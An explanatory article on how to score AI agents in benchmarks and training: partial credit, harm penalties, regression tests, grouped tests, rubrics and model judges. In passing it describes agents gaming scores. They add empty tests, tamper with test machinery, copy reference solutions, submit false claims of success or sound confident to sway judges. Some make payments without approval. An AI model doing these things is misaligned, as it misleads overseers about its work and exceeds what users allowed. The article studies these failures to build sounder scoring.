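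Even rough partial scores can show how far failed runs got, which success rates don't measure. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked with mouse and keyboard, it succeeded on 45% of the tasks and had a mean score of 0.57. When it edited the files through code, it succeeded on 62% and had a mean score of 0.81. Its failed runs averaged about 0.22 with mouse and keyboard and 0.50 through code, so the model also got much further when it failed if it was working through code.

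### Pass thresholds

Another option is to count a run as a success if its partial score reaches some threshold. Li and colleagues use 0.95 in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*. The average success rate across their 17 models is 6.4% at that threshold and 3.2% if a run needs a perfect score, so about half the runs they count as successes are incomplete. The best model, Grok 4.5, completes 13 of the 46 tasks by the 0.95 standard and nine with a perfect score.

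It is reasonable to set the threshold slightly below 1 to allow for faulty checks, but it applies regardless of which checkpoints a run misses. With 27 equal checkpoints, a run that misses one scores 0.963 and passes, even if the missing checkpoint is the submission.

Lower thresholds make this worse. Ye and colleagues count 0.75 as a pass, and Run C would reach that with its claim still unsubmitted. They found that the ranking of models changed little when they moved the threshold between 0.70 and 0.80. That is useful for comparing models, but a customer still can't assume that a run that passed has produced something usable. A scorer who wants a threshold could require the critical checkpoints separately and apply the threshold to the rest.

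### What the last step is worth

The table compares the rules. Its last two columns show how much a correct run gains over Run C by submitting, and how much Run B gains over Run A by submitting a false claim.

| Rule | Run A | Run B | Run C | Gain from correct submission | Gain from false submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Weight 3 on amount and submission | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
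| Half the credit reserved for completion | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Gate-then-average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Softer gate | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Pass threshold of 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pass threshold of 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The strict gate and the 0.95 threshold give no credit for easy checkpoints alone, but they also give Run C the same score as a run that never started. The completion bonus is a decent compromise for this task because it gives the three unfinished runs different scores and keeps any unfinished run below 0.5.

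None of the rules ranks Run A above Run B, because Run B passes the same checkpoints plus one more, and none of them lowers a score for passing an extra checkpoint. *Interlock*'s dependency rule only ties the two runs at 0.4 each. To rank Run A's honest stop above Run B's false claim, the scorer needs a rule that deducts credit for some actions.

### Taking credit away for harm

One such rule is a gate on harm. According to *SO-Arena* (2026), the tool-use benchmark ToolSandbox lists "minefields", events that must not occur, and sets the score to 0 if any of them does. *ClawTrack* (2026), like *Claw-Eval*, multiplies the score by a safety term that is either 0 or 1. If submitting a false claim triggers such a gate and the rest of the score is a plain mean, Run A gets 0.4, Run B gets 0 and Run C gets 0.8. This order seems right. Unlike a gate on missing work, a gate on harm preserves partial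 credit for an agent that merely hasn't finished.

Scoring a harmful run 0 is lenient, because an agent that does nothing also gets 0. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian quote the observation that web benchmarks give 0 both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card. A gate that sets the score to 0 for harm also removes any incentive to repair the harm. Once a false claim has triggered the gate, the agent gains nothing by withdrawing it, unless the scorer looks only at the final state.

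Negative points can deal with both problems. Suppose the scorer takes the plain mean and deducts h for a false claim that is still with the finance department when the run ends. Any h above 0.2 puts Run B below Run A, and any h above 0.6 puts it below a run that does nothing. With h = 1, Run B gets −0.4.

The size of the deduction also determines how sure an agent should be before it submits. Suppose the agent has filled in the claim and thinks it is right with probability q, and otherwise wrong in the way Run B's is. Submitting adds 0.2 either way and costs h with probability 1 − q, so it raises the expected score only if

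q > 1 − 0.2/h

With a deduction of h = 0.4, the agent should submit if it is more than 50% sure. That threshold rises to 80% with h = 1 and 90% with h = 2. A scorer can start from the confidence that the finance department would want and calculate h from it. A bonus for completion lowers the threshold. Under Xu and colleagues' rule with h = 1, it falls from 80% to 60% because a correct submission is worth much more.

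A deduction works only if the final score can go below 0. The softer gate in *PPT-EVAL* stops at 0, so an agent with little credit loses little from a bad guess.

Someone also has to list the harmful actions in advance and detect them. *Claw-Eval* has 125 rules about forbidden actions, but they cover only 86 of its 300 tasks. Programs should do the detecting where possible. Ye and colleagues gave a model judge the full transcript and the grader's source code, and it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the combined system of programs and judges had found. Giving the judge the server logs as well didn't help.

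A drawback of large deductions is that an agent can avoid them by always stopping to ask. Whether Run A deserves credit depends on whether it needed to ask. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) examines this problem in BFCL, a widely cited benchmark for tool use. Two of BFCL's four multi-turn categories include a turn where the agent should ask because it lacks necessary information or a necessary tool. The official scorer skips that turn. When Liu and Han added one line telling GPT-5.4 not to ask, its official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points across three categories, with no detectable improvement in its decisions about when to act. In the category where the request omits a value, GPT-5.4 tried to make a change without that value on 22.8% of the turns where it was missing, up from 11.4%.

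Their alternative uses pairs of tasks that are identical except that one lacks the information:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of complete requests on which the agent acts + share of incomplete requests on which it holds back)

An agent that always acts gets 50%, and so does one that always asks. GPT-5.4 scored 80.7% on this measure, the highest of seven models, but ranked sixth on the same tasks by the official score. The expense claim could have a second version in which one receipt is missing from the inbox. An agent that stopped to ask would then earn credit in the second version and lose credit in the original.

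A benchmark can publish the count of harmful actions beside the score, whatever scoring rule it uses. Rupawalla did this for nine tasks that required approval before a payment. Among the runs that made a payment, Gemini 4 Argon paid without approval or paid an amount that didn't match the approval in 17 of 64, GPT-6.1 Sol in 13 of 63, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11 of 61 and Grok 4.7 in none of 67. All 41 violations scored 0. Grok, the only model with no violations, still had the lowest mean reward of the four across the 25 multi-turn tasks.

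## Scoring code by the share of tests passed

The tests that come with a software project can serve as checkpoints. But in an existing project, most of them pass before the agent has done anything, so with a large enough test suite, an agent can score 0.99 without changing any code.

### Target tests and regression tests

A scorer can sort a project's tests by running each one on the agent's starting code and on a reference solution. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) did this in *SWE-EVO* for 48 tasks in which an agent must update a Python project from one release to the next, using the release notes as instructions.

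| Result on the starting code | Result on the reference solution | What the test is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Target test: has the agent made the requested change? |
| Passes | Passes | Regression test: does the old behaviour still work? |
| Either | Fails | Nothing, because a correct solution can fail it |

Papers often label target tests FAIL_TO_PASS and regression tests PASS_TO_PASS. If there are T target tests and G regression tests, and the agent repairs f target tests and breaks b regression tests, then

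test share = (f + G − b) / (T + G)

share repaired = f / T

share broken = b / G

The average *SWE-EVO* task has 81.4 target tests and 793 regression tests, so at those averages an agent that changed nothing would pass about 91% of all the tests. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that bug-fixing tasks typically have ten to a hundred times as many regression tests as target tests.

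### How regression tests dilute the score

Suppose a task has 10 target tests and 990 regression tests. The untouched program passes 990 of the 1,000 tests, or 99.0%. A patch that repairs 6 target tests and breaks 3 regression tests passes 993, or 99.3%. Separate counts show that the patch repaired 60% of the target tests and broke 0.3% of the regression tests. Someone who saw only the share of tests passed would probably conclude that the patch had done almost nothing.

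Very different patches can also get the same score.

| Target tests repaired | Regression tests broken | Test share | Share repaired, with a gate on regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0 | 99.3% | 30% |
| 6 | 3 | 99.3% | 0% |
| 10 | 7 | 99.3% | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 99.9% | 0% |

Subtracting the starting score doesn't solve this. The net gain, (f − b) / T, is an improvement because it is 0% for the untouched program, but it is 30% for all three patches with a test share of 99.3%. It treats one broken test as cancelling one repaired test, which few users would accept if the broken test covered payments.

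Reporting the two shares separately avoids the problem and requires no extra test runs. Since a broken share of 0.3% looks negligible whatever the three tests cover, it helps to give the number of broken tests and their names as well. To rank agents or produce a single reward for training, someone still has to decide how heavily to penalize a regression.

### A gate on regressions

Le and colleagues use a gate. Their Fix Rate, the last column of the table above, is

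- f / T, if every regression test still passes;
- 0, if any regression test fails.

They argue that a valid change must add the requested behaviour without breaking what already works. The gate removes the dilution because passing regression tests no longer earns credit. But a patch that repairs all ten target tests and breaks one regression test gets the same score as no patch. Le and colleagues suggest reporting the separate shares as a diagnostic, so a developer can tell an unfinished change from a harmful one.

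The gate also becomes stricter as the test suite grows. If a patch has a 0.1% chance of breaking each of 793 regression tests, independently of the others, it breaks at least one about 55% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, which makes the true figure lower, but a test that occasionally fails at random would also make a patch fail the gate. Before using such a gate, a scorer should run the regression tests several times on the reference solution and drop any that don't pass every time. In their training reward, Cui and colleagues subtract a penalty for regressions instead of withholding all the credit.

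In the *SWE-EVO* results, the average failed run got little partial credit. GPT-5.4, which had the best average over two agent frameworks, fully resolved 25% of the tasks and had a Fix Rate of 34%, so it must have averaged about 12% on the tasks it didn't resolve, including the zeros for regressions.

Ranking by Fix Rate instead of tasks resolved changed the order of the models. GPT-5 rose from seventh of 18 to third. Neither order is very reliable, because there were only 48 tasks, so each is worth 2.08 percentage points, and the top seven models were within about five points of each other on tasks resolved.

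### Which tests to count

A task that starts from an empty folder has no regression tests. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), an agent has to build a whole Python library from a written description. The scorer then runs the test suite of the real library that the description was based on.

The obvious denominator is the number of tests in the suite, but some of them may not run. The test runner has to load a test file before running its tests, and a file that needs a missing module doesn't load. Suppose the suite has 200 tests and only 50 of them load, all of which pass. The agent gets 100% if the scorer divides by the tests that ran, and 25% if it divides by the full suite. Dividing by the tests that ran would reward an agent for leaving out whatever the hardest tests need.

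*CodeTeam* (2026) compares several ways of organising agents on *NL2Repo-Bench*. It reports the share of tests passed out of the full suite, and separately counts "harness-clean" runs, in which every test that loaded passed, even if only a few loaded. No agent passed a full suite in 520 attempts with each method.

The opposite mistake is to give an agent no credit because one file didn't load. *NL2Repo-Bench* changed the way its tests run so that those that load still run, and the agent gets credit for the ones it passes.

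A scorer also has to decide how to average over tasks. Going by the averages above, *SWE-EVO* has about 3,900 target tests, and 2,774 of them belong to a single task. If the scorer pooled all the tests, that task would determine about 71% of the result. Le and colleagues instead calculate a Fix Rate for each task and then average the rates, so every task counts equally.

### When the agent's own tests count

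Regression tests cause this dilution from the start, and an agent can also cause it by adding empty tests, which check nothing and always pass. If an agent passes 6 of 10 tests and then adds 40 empty ones, it passes 46 of 50, or 92%, even though the program is no better. With 390 empty tests, it would reach 99%.

Adding empty tests raises the score only if the score is the share of tests passed and tests written by the agent count towards it, for example because the scorer runs every test it finds in the project folder. Under binary completion, adding them gains nothing because the four failing tests still fail.

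The remedy is to fix the list of tests that count before the agent starts, run those tests from a copy that the agent can't edit, and treat a missing test as a failure. *SWE-EVO* stores the names of the target and regression tests with each task. *NL2Repo-Bench* keeps its tests out of the agent's workspace and runs them after the agent has finished.

When a task includes writing tests, an agent should get credit for good ones. A scorer can apply the same rule that defines a target test, and count an agent's test only if it fails on the starting code and passes on a reference solution. An empty test passes on both, so it gets no credit. The rule will also reject some good tests, such as those that depend on a function name the reference solution doesn't use.

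A frozen list only determines which tests the scorer counts. It can still include all 990 regression tests. An agent may also pass the listed tests without doing the work, either by tampering with the test machinery or, as *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports, by copying a reference solution from the project's version history.

### What current benchmarks report

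SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes one reported problem in an existing project, counts a task as solved only if every target test and every regression test passes. *SWE-EVO* uses the same rule for its main score and also reports the Fix Rate. *NL2Repo-Bench* reports the number of libraries that pass every test alongside the mean share of tests passed.

The case for requiring code to pass every test is that users need software that works. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (2026) points out that in production, code that passes 99% of its tests is still buggy, and a single critical failure can be catastrophic. The dilution example strengthens this argument, because the program that passes 99% of its tests there is the one the user had asked the agent to fix.

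Requiring every test to pass is less informative when almost no run succeeds. In the original *NL2Repo-Bench* results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 working through Claude Code had the highest test share, 40.2%, but completed three of the 104 libraries. The older Claude Sonnet 4 had a share of 37.0% and completed five. A difference of two libraries could easily be luck, so the test share is probably the better guide to which agent was stronger. But anyone who wanted a finished library would have got one less than 5% of the time with either agent.

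Newer models do much better. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) reports that on *NL2Repo-Bench*, the mean share of tests passed is 75.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 56.8% for GPT-5.6-sol. On SWE-bench Verified, the two are nearly tied at 96.0% and 96.2%. Most of the difference between the benchmarks must come from the tasks, since building a library is much harder than fixing one problem.

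### Groups that pay only when every test passes

Human programming contests have used both all-or-nothing scoring and partial credit for decades. At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a university competition, a team solves a problem only if its program passes every hidden test. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school students, gives partial credit, but not for individual tests.

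Each IOI problem is worth up to 100 points and consists of several subtasks. Erdősné Németh and Zsakó (2018) explain that the organisers group together the tests that call for the same efficiency, or for the same simplified version of the problem. A group pays its points only if the program passes every test in it. If s is 1 for a passed test and 0 for a failed one, and group g is worth w points, the score is

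total = the sum over all groups g of w(g) × (the lowest s in group g)

Suppose a problem has 50 tests with small inputs and 10 with large ones, and the organisers give 30 points to the small group and 70 to the large group. A slow program that handles all the small inputs and two of the large ones gets 30 points, though it passes 52 of the 60 tests, or 87%. Adding more small-input tests would raise that percentage but leave the score at 30 points, so grouping also stops extra easy tests from diluting the weight of the hard ones.

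Grouping suits software tasks for the same reason. A scorer could group all the tests for one feature and award the points only if the feature worked. But the agent could then lose all the group's points because of one faulty test, and someone has to decide which tests belong together. Even the IOI makes exceptions to its all-or-nothing rule, as the IOI 2025 *Contest Rules* provide for subtasks with partial scoring.

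IOI contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best result on each subtask, according to *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025). A contestant could therefore get full marks from several programs, none of which solves the whole problem. A user of software needs one version that does everything, so a scorer should take the results for every test group from the final version instead of combining the best results from several versions.

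In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system on the IOI 2026 problems under the contestants' time and submission limits. It scored 535.4 out of 600, beating the top human contestant's 498.27.

Experiments by Ficek and colleagues on the 2025 contests also give some evidence that subtask scores help an AI system improve its work. The system submitted programs, received the results and tried again, for up to five rounds. On the IOI problems, where it received a score for each subtask, the larger of their two general models went from 343.9 to 502.0 points. On the 12 ICPC problems, where it received only a pass or fail for each program, the same model went from 9.0 problems solved to 9.6 and stopped improving after two rounds. They think the pass-or-fail results gave it less information to use. That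 is plausible, but the model also had less room to improve on the ICPC problems because it had solved three quarters of them in the first round.

### Grouping and weighting by difficulty

The olympiad's organisers know what each group of tests is meant to show. A training set with tens of thousands of problems needs a cheaper method. *MiMo* (2025), a report on a language model from Xiaomi, adapts the olympiad's idea by measuring difficulty. Several models attempt each problem many times, and the developers group its tests by how often the attempts pass them. They then reward the model in training in one of two ways:

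- under the strict scheme, a group pays only if the program passes every test in that group and in all the easier groups;
- under the soft scheme, each group's points are split equally among its tests, and every passed test pays its part.

Suppose a problem has 14 easy, 4 medium and 2 hard tests, and each group is worth a third of the reward.

| Tests passed | Test share | Soft scheme | Strict scheme |
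|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 easy, 3 medium, 1 hard | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| All 14 easy, no others | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 13 easy, all 4 medium, both hard | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0 |

The soft scheme is a weighted test share. It keeps the 14 easy tests from making up most of the score but still gives credit for scattered passes. The strict scheme gives no credit for scattered passes, and it gives a 0 to the program in the last row, which fails a single easy test. If that test covers an empty input that the program doesn't handle, one extra line of code might raise the reward from 0 to 1.

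Tests grouped by pass rate may have nothing else in common, so passing a whole group, unlike passing an olympiad subtask, doesn't show that the program can do any particular thing. The difficulties also depend on which models made the attempts, and may need to be measured again when stronger models appear.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They had three models attempt each problem and averaged the pass rates for each test, giving stronger models more weight. They then labelled roughly the easiest third of a problem's tests easy and the hardest third hard, and calculated a weighted share of tests passed in which harder tests counted more. Using this share as a training reward brought no gain. The trained model solved 40.4% of new problems at the first attempt, compared with 40.9% when the reward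 was the plain share. Li and colleagues had to approximate *MiMo*'s scheme because Xiaomi hasn't published all the details. They also used contest problems, and the results could differ for larger software tasks.

### Why a high share can hide a wrong method

Weighting may have failed to help because a test share, weighted or not, is a poor measure of how close a program is to being right. In one problem Li and colleagues describe, a program must find, for each position in a grid of numbers, the remainder when the product of all the other numbers is divided by 12,345. One program multiplied all the numbers together and then divided by each in turn. It passed 84% of the tests, but it would need a different method to pass the rest, because on a large grid the product becomes so large that the program runs out of time. Another program used a more promising method but passed fewer tests because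 of a logical error.

To find out how common this is, they took 392 problems on which none of a model's 16 attempts passed every test. A second model compared each failed program with a correct one and judged whether it was nearly right or used an unproductive method, such as a different algorithm or one that was far too slow. Of these problems, 318 had programs of both kinds. On 116 of those 318 (36.5%), the best program with an unproductive method passed more tests than the best nearly right program.

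The classification depends on a model's judgement, but it seems fairly robust, since the figure stayed between 28.8% and 37.4% when Li and colleagues changed the instructions and the judging model. The figure may not apply to easier problems, because none of the solving model's attempts at these problems was a complete solution. However, partial credit matters most for hard problems like these. The effect on training depends on how test shares compare with binary rewards.

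A program that uses a wrong method can still pass a high share of the tests, because many tests use small or ordinary inputs, on which a slow or slightly wrong program gives the right answer. Tests also overlap, and as with checkpoints, the number of tests for a behaviour sets its weight. If 80 out of 100 tests check the same behaviour, a program that gets this behaviour right passes at least 80% of the tests, even if it can't do anything else the task requires.

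Overlap between tests can also make a score too low. *NL2Repo-Bench* attributes many failures to import errors, including some where the code's logic was right but the agent had set up the package incorrectly, for instance by leaving out a file that Python needs to recognise a folder as a package. Such a mistake can make most of the tests fail, even if it would take only a few seconds to fix.

Better tests reduce these problems but are hard to write. Forišek found in *On the Suitability of Programming Tasks for Automated Evaluation* that test inputs in programming contests often let some flawed programs pass. Forišek also describes the first aim of olympiad scoring as giving a reasonably efficient correct algorithm more points than an incorrect one. Before using a test suite, a scorer can check whether it does this by writing a few programs that use a plausible but wrong method and seeing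 how many tests they pass. If one passes 84%, the suite needs more tests that the method fails, or a group of such tests worth most of the points.

No test suite can measure everything users want from code. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their Fix Rate doesn't measure code quality or how easy the code will be to maintain, and an agent can pass every test with a patch that programmers wouldn't want to take over.

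## Writing a rubric and having a model judge it

Programmers can tell whether they would want to take over a patch, but having them read every patch is slow and expensive. A scorer can instead write a rubric of what programmers would look for and have a model judge each patch against it. Rubrics can also cover emails and research reports.

Suppose the expense claim is missing a receipt, and the agent has to email the finance department about it. A small rubric for the email might look like this.

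| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| The email identifies the missing receipt by date and amount | 4 |
| The email explains why the receipt is missing | 3 |
| The email asks the department to accept the claim without it | 3 |
| The email contains the user's full card number | −5 |

The last criterion describes a fault, so its weight is negative.

### Writing the criteria

Narrow criteria are easier to judge than broad ones. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Its rubrics split each paper's results into smaller and smaller requirements until an expert can check each one in under 15 minutes, for a total of 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from an author of the paper being reproduced.

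A model can write rubrics with much less human labour, but it makes some typical mistakes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that models often add requirements that the user never stated, so an agent that did everything it was asked still loses points. A model that writes and applies a rubric in the same step also tends to fit the criteria to whatever the agent did. Rosset and colleagues therefore have a model write the rubric from the task alone, before any model looks at the run. By their informal estimate, better rubrics accounted for about half of the improvement in their judge's agreement with people.

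*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* requires every criterion to come with a phrase copied word for word from the task's instruction, and a program rejects the criterion if the phrase isn't there. This proves that the criterion has a source, but the rubric can still leave out something important.

Each criterion should cover one thing, and one mistake shouldn't fail two criteria. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a method for training agents on rubric scores, gives both rules to the model that writes the criteria. "The agent logs in correctly and reads every page of results" should be two criteria, because an agent can do either without the other. But an agent that searches the wrong music list could fail both "uses the right source" and "selects the right songs", so these should be one criterion.

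Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances. In an example from Rosset and colleagues, a user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones. The rubric needs a criterion for each case, but once it is clear what the shop had, the scorer should leave the criterion that doesn't apply out of the total.

### Setting the weights

Starace and colleagues weight criteria by their importance to the paper, not by their difficulty. Their rubrics are trees, like those of *Mind2Web 2*, but the score at each level is a plain weighted mean with no gate. The criteria in a branch share its weight, so adding criteria doesn't make the branch count for more.

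*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build financial spreadsheets, gets the same effect by giving each category of criteria a fixed weight. When every criterion applies, the weights of individual criteria range from 0.08% of the score for the right file extension to 10.36% for the accuracy of the final calculation.

Faults need a slightly different formula. Let P be the total weight of the requirements and N the total weight of the faults, ignoring the minus signs. There are two common ways to calculate the score:

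score with deductions = (weight of requirements met − weight of faults present) / P

score with credit for avoiding faults = (weight of requirements met + weight of faults avoided) / (P + N)

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) uses the first formula for research reports. The second formula rescales the first so that the worst possible run scores 0 and the best scores 1. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning in law and finance, proposes rescaling from the lowest possible score because it makes the wording of the criteria matter less. Under the second formula, "contains the card number" with weight −5 and "does not contain the card number" with weight 5 give the same result.

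For the email, P is 10 and N is 5.

| What the agent did | With deductions | With credit for avoiding faults |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote no email | 0 | 0.33 |
| Only identified the receipt | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Met all three requirements but included the card number | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Met all three requirements without the card number | 1 | 1 |
| Sent only the card number | −0.5 | 0 |

Both formulas put the runs in the same order, but the second gives an agent 0.33 for doing nothing. This credit also varies between tasks, because it depends on how many faults the rubric's author thought of. The first formula therefore seems better for agent work. *MetaRubric* (2026) gets the same result by counting each avoided fault as a fulfilled criterion, then subtracting the total weight of the faults as a fixed offset.

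Rubrics tend to list many things that an answer should contain and few that it should avoid, so adding material often raises the score even if some of it is wrong. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) includes a judge prompt with a suggested minimum deduction for each fault, equal to the points the answer could gain by meeting more of the requirements that the fault criterion is meant to protect. This minimum is sensible, but a fault such as leaking a card number may deserve a larger deduction because of the harm it could do.

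Negative weights can also confuse the judge. If the judge marks the card-number criterion "satisfied" because the email is fine, the scorer deducts five points from a good email. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) therefore tells its judge that "satisfied" on such a criterion means the fault is literally present, whatever the document's overall quality.

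### What the judge should read

A judge can read the agent's own report, the record of its steps, or what it produced. As with checkpoints, the report is the weakest evidence that the agent did the work. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), two web agents succeeded almost equally often, but one had instructions to sound confident, and judges overrated that one by about 20 percentage points.

The judge should still see the agent's report, because a false claim of success is a fault in itself. Rosset and colleagues have the judge score the rubric once without the screenshots and once with them, which exposes claims that the screenshots don't support. When the screenshots contradict what the agent said, the judge goes by the screenshots.

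A judge needs the record of steps to grade work that leaves no trace in the final state. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* relies on the record alone and accepts only tool outputs and file contents as evidence. But a record may not show what the agent finally saved. People who read only the records gave runs that had passed the official tests an average progress rating of 8.86 out of 10, and runs that had failed an average of 7.88. In one run, the record supported all nine criteria, but the saved file failed the official tests.

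The product is usually the best evidence of what the user has. Starace and colleagues rerun the agent's code on a fresh machine before grading, which separates results the code produces from numbers the agent typed in. They then choose the evidence to suit each criterion.

| What the criterion covers | Main evidence for the judge |
|---|---|
| The code for a method is correct | Source code and the script that runs it |
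| An experiment ran | Source code, the script and the log of the fresh run |
| A result matches the paper | The script, the log and the output files, but no source code |

For the missing receipt, the judge should read the email in the sent folder. To check that the explanation is true, it would also need the user's messages or files.

If a run is too long for the judge, the scorer can select evidence from it instead of summarising it as DeepRed does. Starace and colleagues have the judge rank the files by relevance and read only the top ten when they don't all fit in its context. Rosset and colleagues select the most relevant screenshots separately for each criterion, so that evidence from early in the run isn't left out. They also check the run separately for harmful side effects that the criteria don't cover, such as an unrequested item in a shopping basket.

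The judge should point to the evidence for each verdict, whatever material it reads. Gandhi and colleagues tell the judge to quote or cite the relevant moments, then decide, then give a short justification. A person can then check the verdict without reading the whole run.

A judge can quote evidence without basing its verdict on it. To test this, *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* took 218 criteria that the judge had marked as met and replaced the decisive evidence for each with a plausible but wrong value. The judge changed 73.5% of its verdicts to "no" and a few more to "can't tell", but still accepted about 22% of the criteria.

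### When the answer is neither yes nor no

Sometimes the judge can't find enough evidence, or the situation that a criterion describes never arose. The three schemes handle these cases differently.

| | *PaperBench* | Grounded checklist | *DRACO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | Pass or fail | Yes, no or abstain | +1, −1 or 0 |
| Score | Weighted mean at each level of the tree | yes / (yes + no) | (passed − failed) / (passed + failed) |
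| Range | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Not enough evidence | Fail | Abstain, left out of the score | −1 |
| Situation never arose | No separate verdict | No separate verdict | 0, left out of the score |

*DRACO*'s score is equivalent to twice the share of applicable criteria passed, minus 1. The important difference from the other formulas is which criteria count. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, of which a run meets six and fails two. If the record doesn't show whether the run met the other two, the checklist gives it 6/8, or 0.75, while *DRACO* counts both as failures and gives (6 − 4)/10, or 0.2, equivalent to a share of 0.6. If the other two never applied, *DRACO* leaves them out and gives (6 − 2)/8, or 0.5, equivalent to a share of 0.75.

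Leaving out criteria that never applied prevents the unearned credit that *Claw-Eval* gives for robustness. If a criterion covers recovery from errors and no error occurred, Gandhi and colleagues require a verdict of 0. A drawback of *DRACO*'s scale is that a run scores 0 both when no criterion applies and when it passes half of its criteria.

Abstaining is riskier, because a run can score well by leaving little evidence. A run with two criteria met and six abstentions gets a checklist score of 1.0. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* therefore reports the score alongside the share of criteria that the judge could decide, which is 25% in this example. On SWE-bench Verified, the judge abstained on 42.1% of criteria, and scores were tied in 58 of 74 pairs of one solved and one unsolved run.

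Counting every abstention as a failure would widen the average gap between passing and failing runs, but it would also penalise agents for missing records. Whether the judge should fail the agent or abstain depends on why the evidence is missing. If the judge can inspect the final state and a required file isn't there, the agent has failed that criterion, but if the recording software cut the log short, the judge should abstain.

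An agent can also do everything right and still not get the user what they wanted. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that finds the right product but can't add it to the basket because the site requires a login the agent doesn't have. The agent gets full marks for its conduct, and a separate yes-or-no verdict records that the user's goal wasn't achieved. Reporting only the conduct score would make the run look like a completed purchase.

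### How a judge's errors change the score

To measure a judge, a scorer needs people to label the same criteria without seeing its verdicts. Two error rates matter:

a = share of unmet criteria that the judge accepts

r = share of met criteria that the judge rejects

If a run truly meets a share s of its equally weighted criteria, its expected score is

s × (1 − r) + (1 − s) × a

Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria, and the judge marks 10% of unmet criteria as met and 5% of met criteria as unmet. A run that meets two criteria should score 0.10. On average, the judge marks 1.9 of the two met criteria and 1.8 of the 18 unmet ones as met, so the expected score is 3.7/20, or 0.185. A run that meets 18 criteria should score 0.90, but its expected score is 0.865.

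The judge inflates the scores of barely started runs most, because those runs have the most unmet criteria that it can accept by mistake. With these error rates, scores are too high on average for runs that meet less than two thirds of the criteria and too low for runs that meet more. The average scores of the two runs differ by 0.68, although the true difference is 0.80.

Real judges can be more lopsided. To save money, Gandhi and colleagues tried using the model being trained as its own judge, and compared its verdicts with GPT-5.4's. The two agreed on 89.4% of 60,689 verdicts, but a judge that passed everything would have agreed with GPT-5.4 on 72.0%. The model passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 failed, and failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 passed. The last column below shows how those rates would change a score if GPT-5.4 were always right, which nobody has established.

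| Criteria truly met, out of 20 | True score | Expected score with a = 10%, r = 5% | Expected score with a = 30.4%, r = 1.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.185 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.65 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.865 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A scorer who knows both rates can correct an average over many runs:

estimated true mean = (observed mean − a) / (1 − a − r)

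This works only if the rates are about the same for the new runs as for the labelled ones. It isn't much use for a single run, because chance also affects the score. If the errors are independent, the score of the run that meets two criteria has a standard deviation of about 0.07 around its expected value of 0.185.

This correction needs more than a single accuracy figure, because a judge that accepts everything is right 90% of the time on runs that meet 18 of 20 criteria. The labelled sample therefore needs plenty of unmet criteria. With 100 of them, an estimate of 10% for a has a standard error of about three percentage points, and more if many come from the same run. Some of the unmet criteria should be near misses. *OSWORLD 2.0* uses a judge prompt only after it is consistently accurate on both correct final states and wrong ones that are easy to confuse with them.

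### How well judges agree with people

Comparing a judge with a benchmark's existing test scripts saves labour, but the scripts can reject successful runs, as they did on WebArena-Lite. For *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two annotators reviewed the runs that the scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a computer-use benchmark, had marked as failures. One found 37 successful runs and the other 35, with 34 in common. A judge that correctly accepted those runs would look too lenient when compared with the scripts.

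*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) has a good procedure for sorting out such cases. Two groups of people independently label each recorded failure as a real failure by the agent, a mistake by the checker, a broken task, or unclear. Only the real failures count against the agent.

*PaperBench* (Starace et al.) compared model judges with human grades on partial replications of five papers. It measured agreement by F1, which accounts for both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. A perfect judge would score 1, and random guessing scored 0.49. The judge chosen for the benchmark, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 0.83 and cost about $66 per submission. The paper estimates that an expert would need about 12 hours per submission, at about $100 an hour. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830 per submission.

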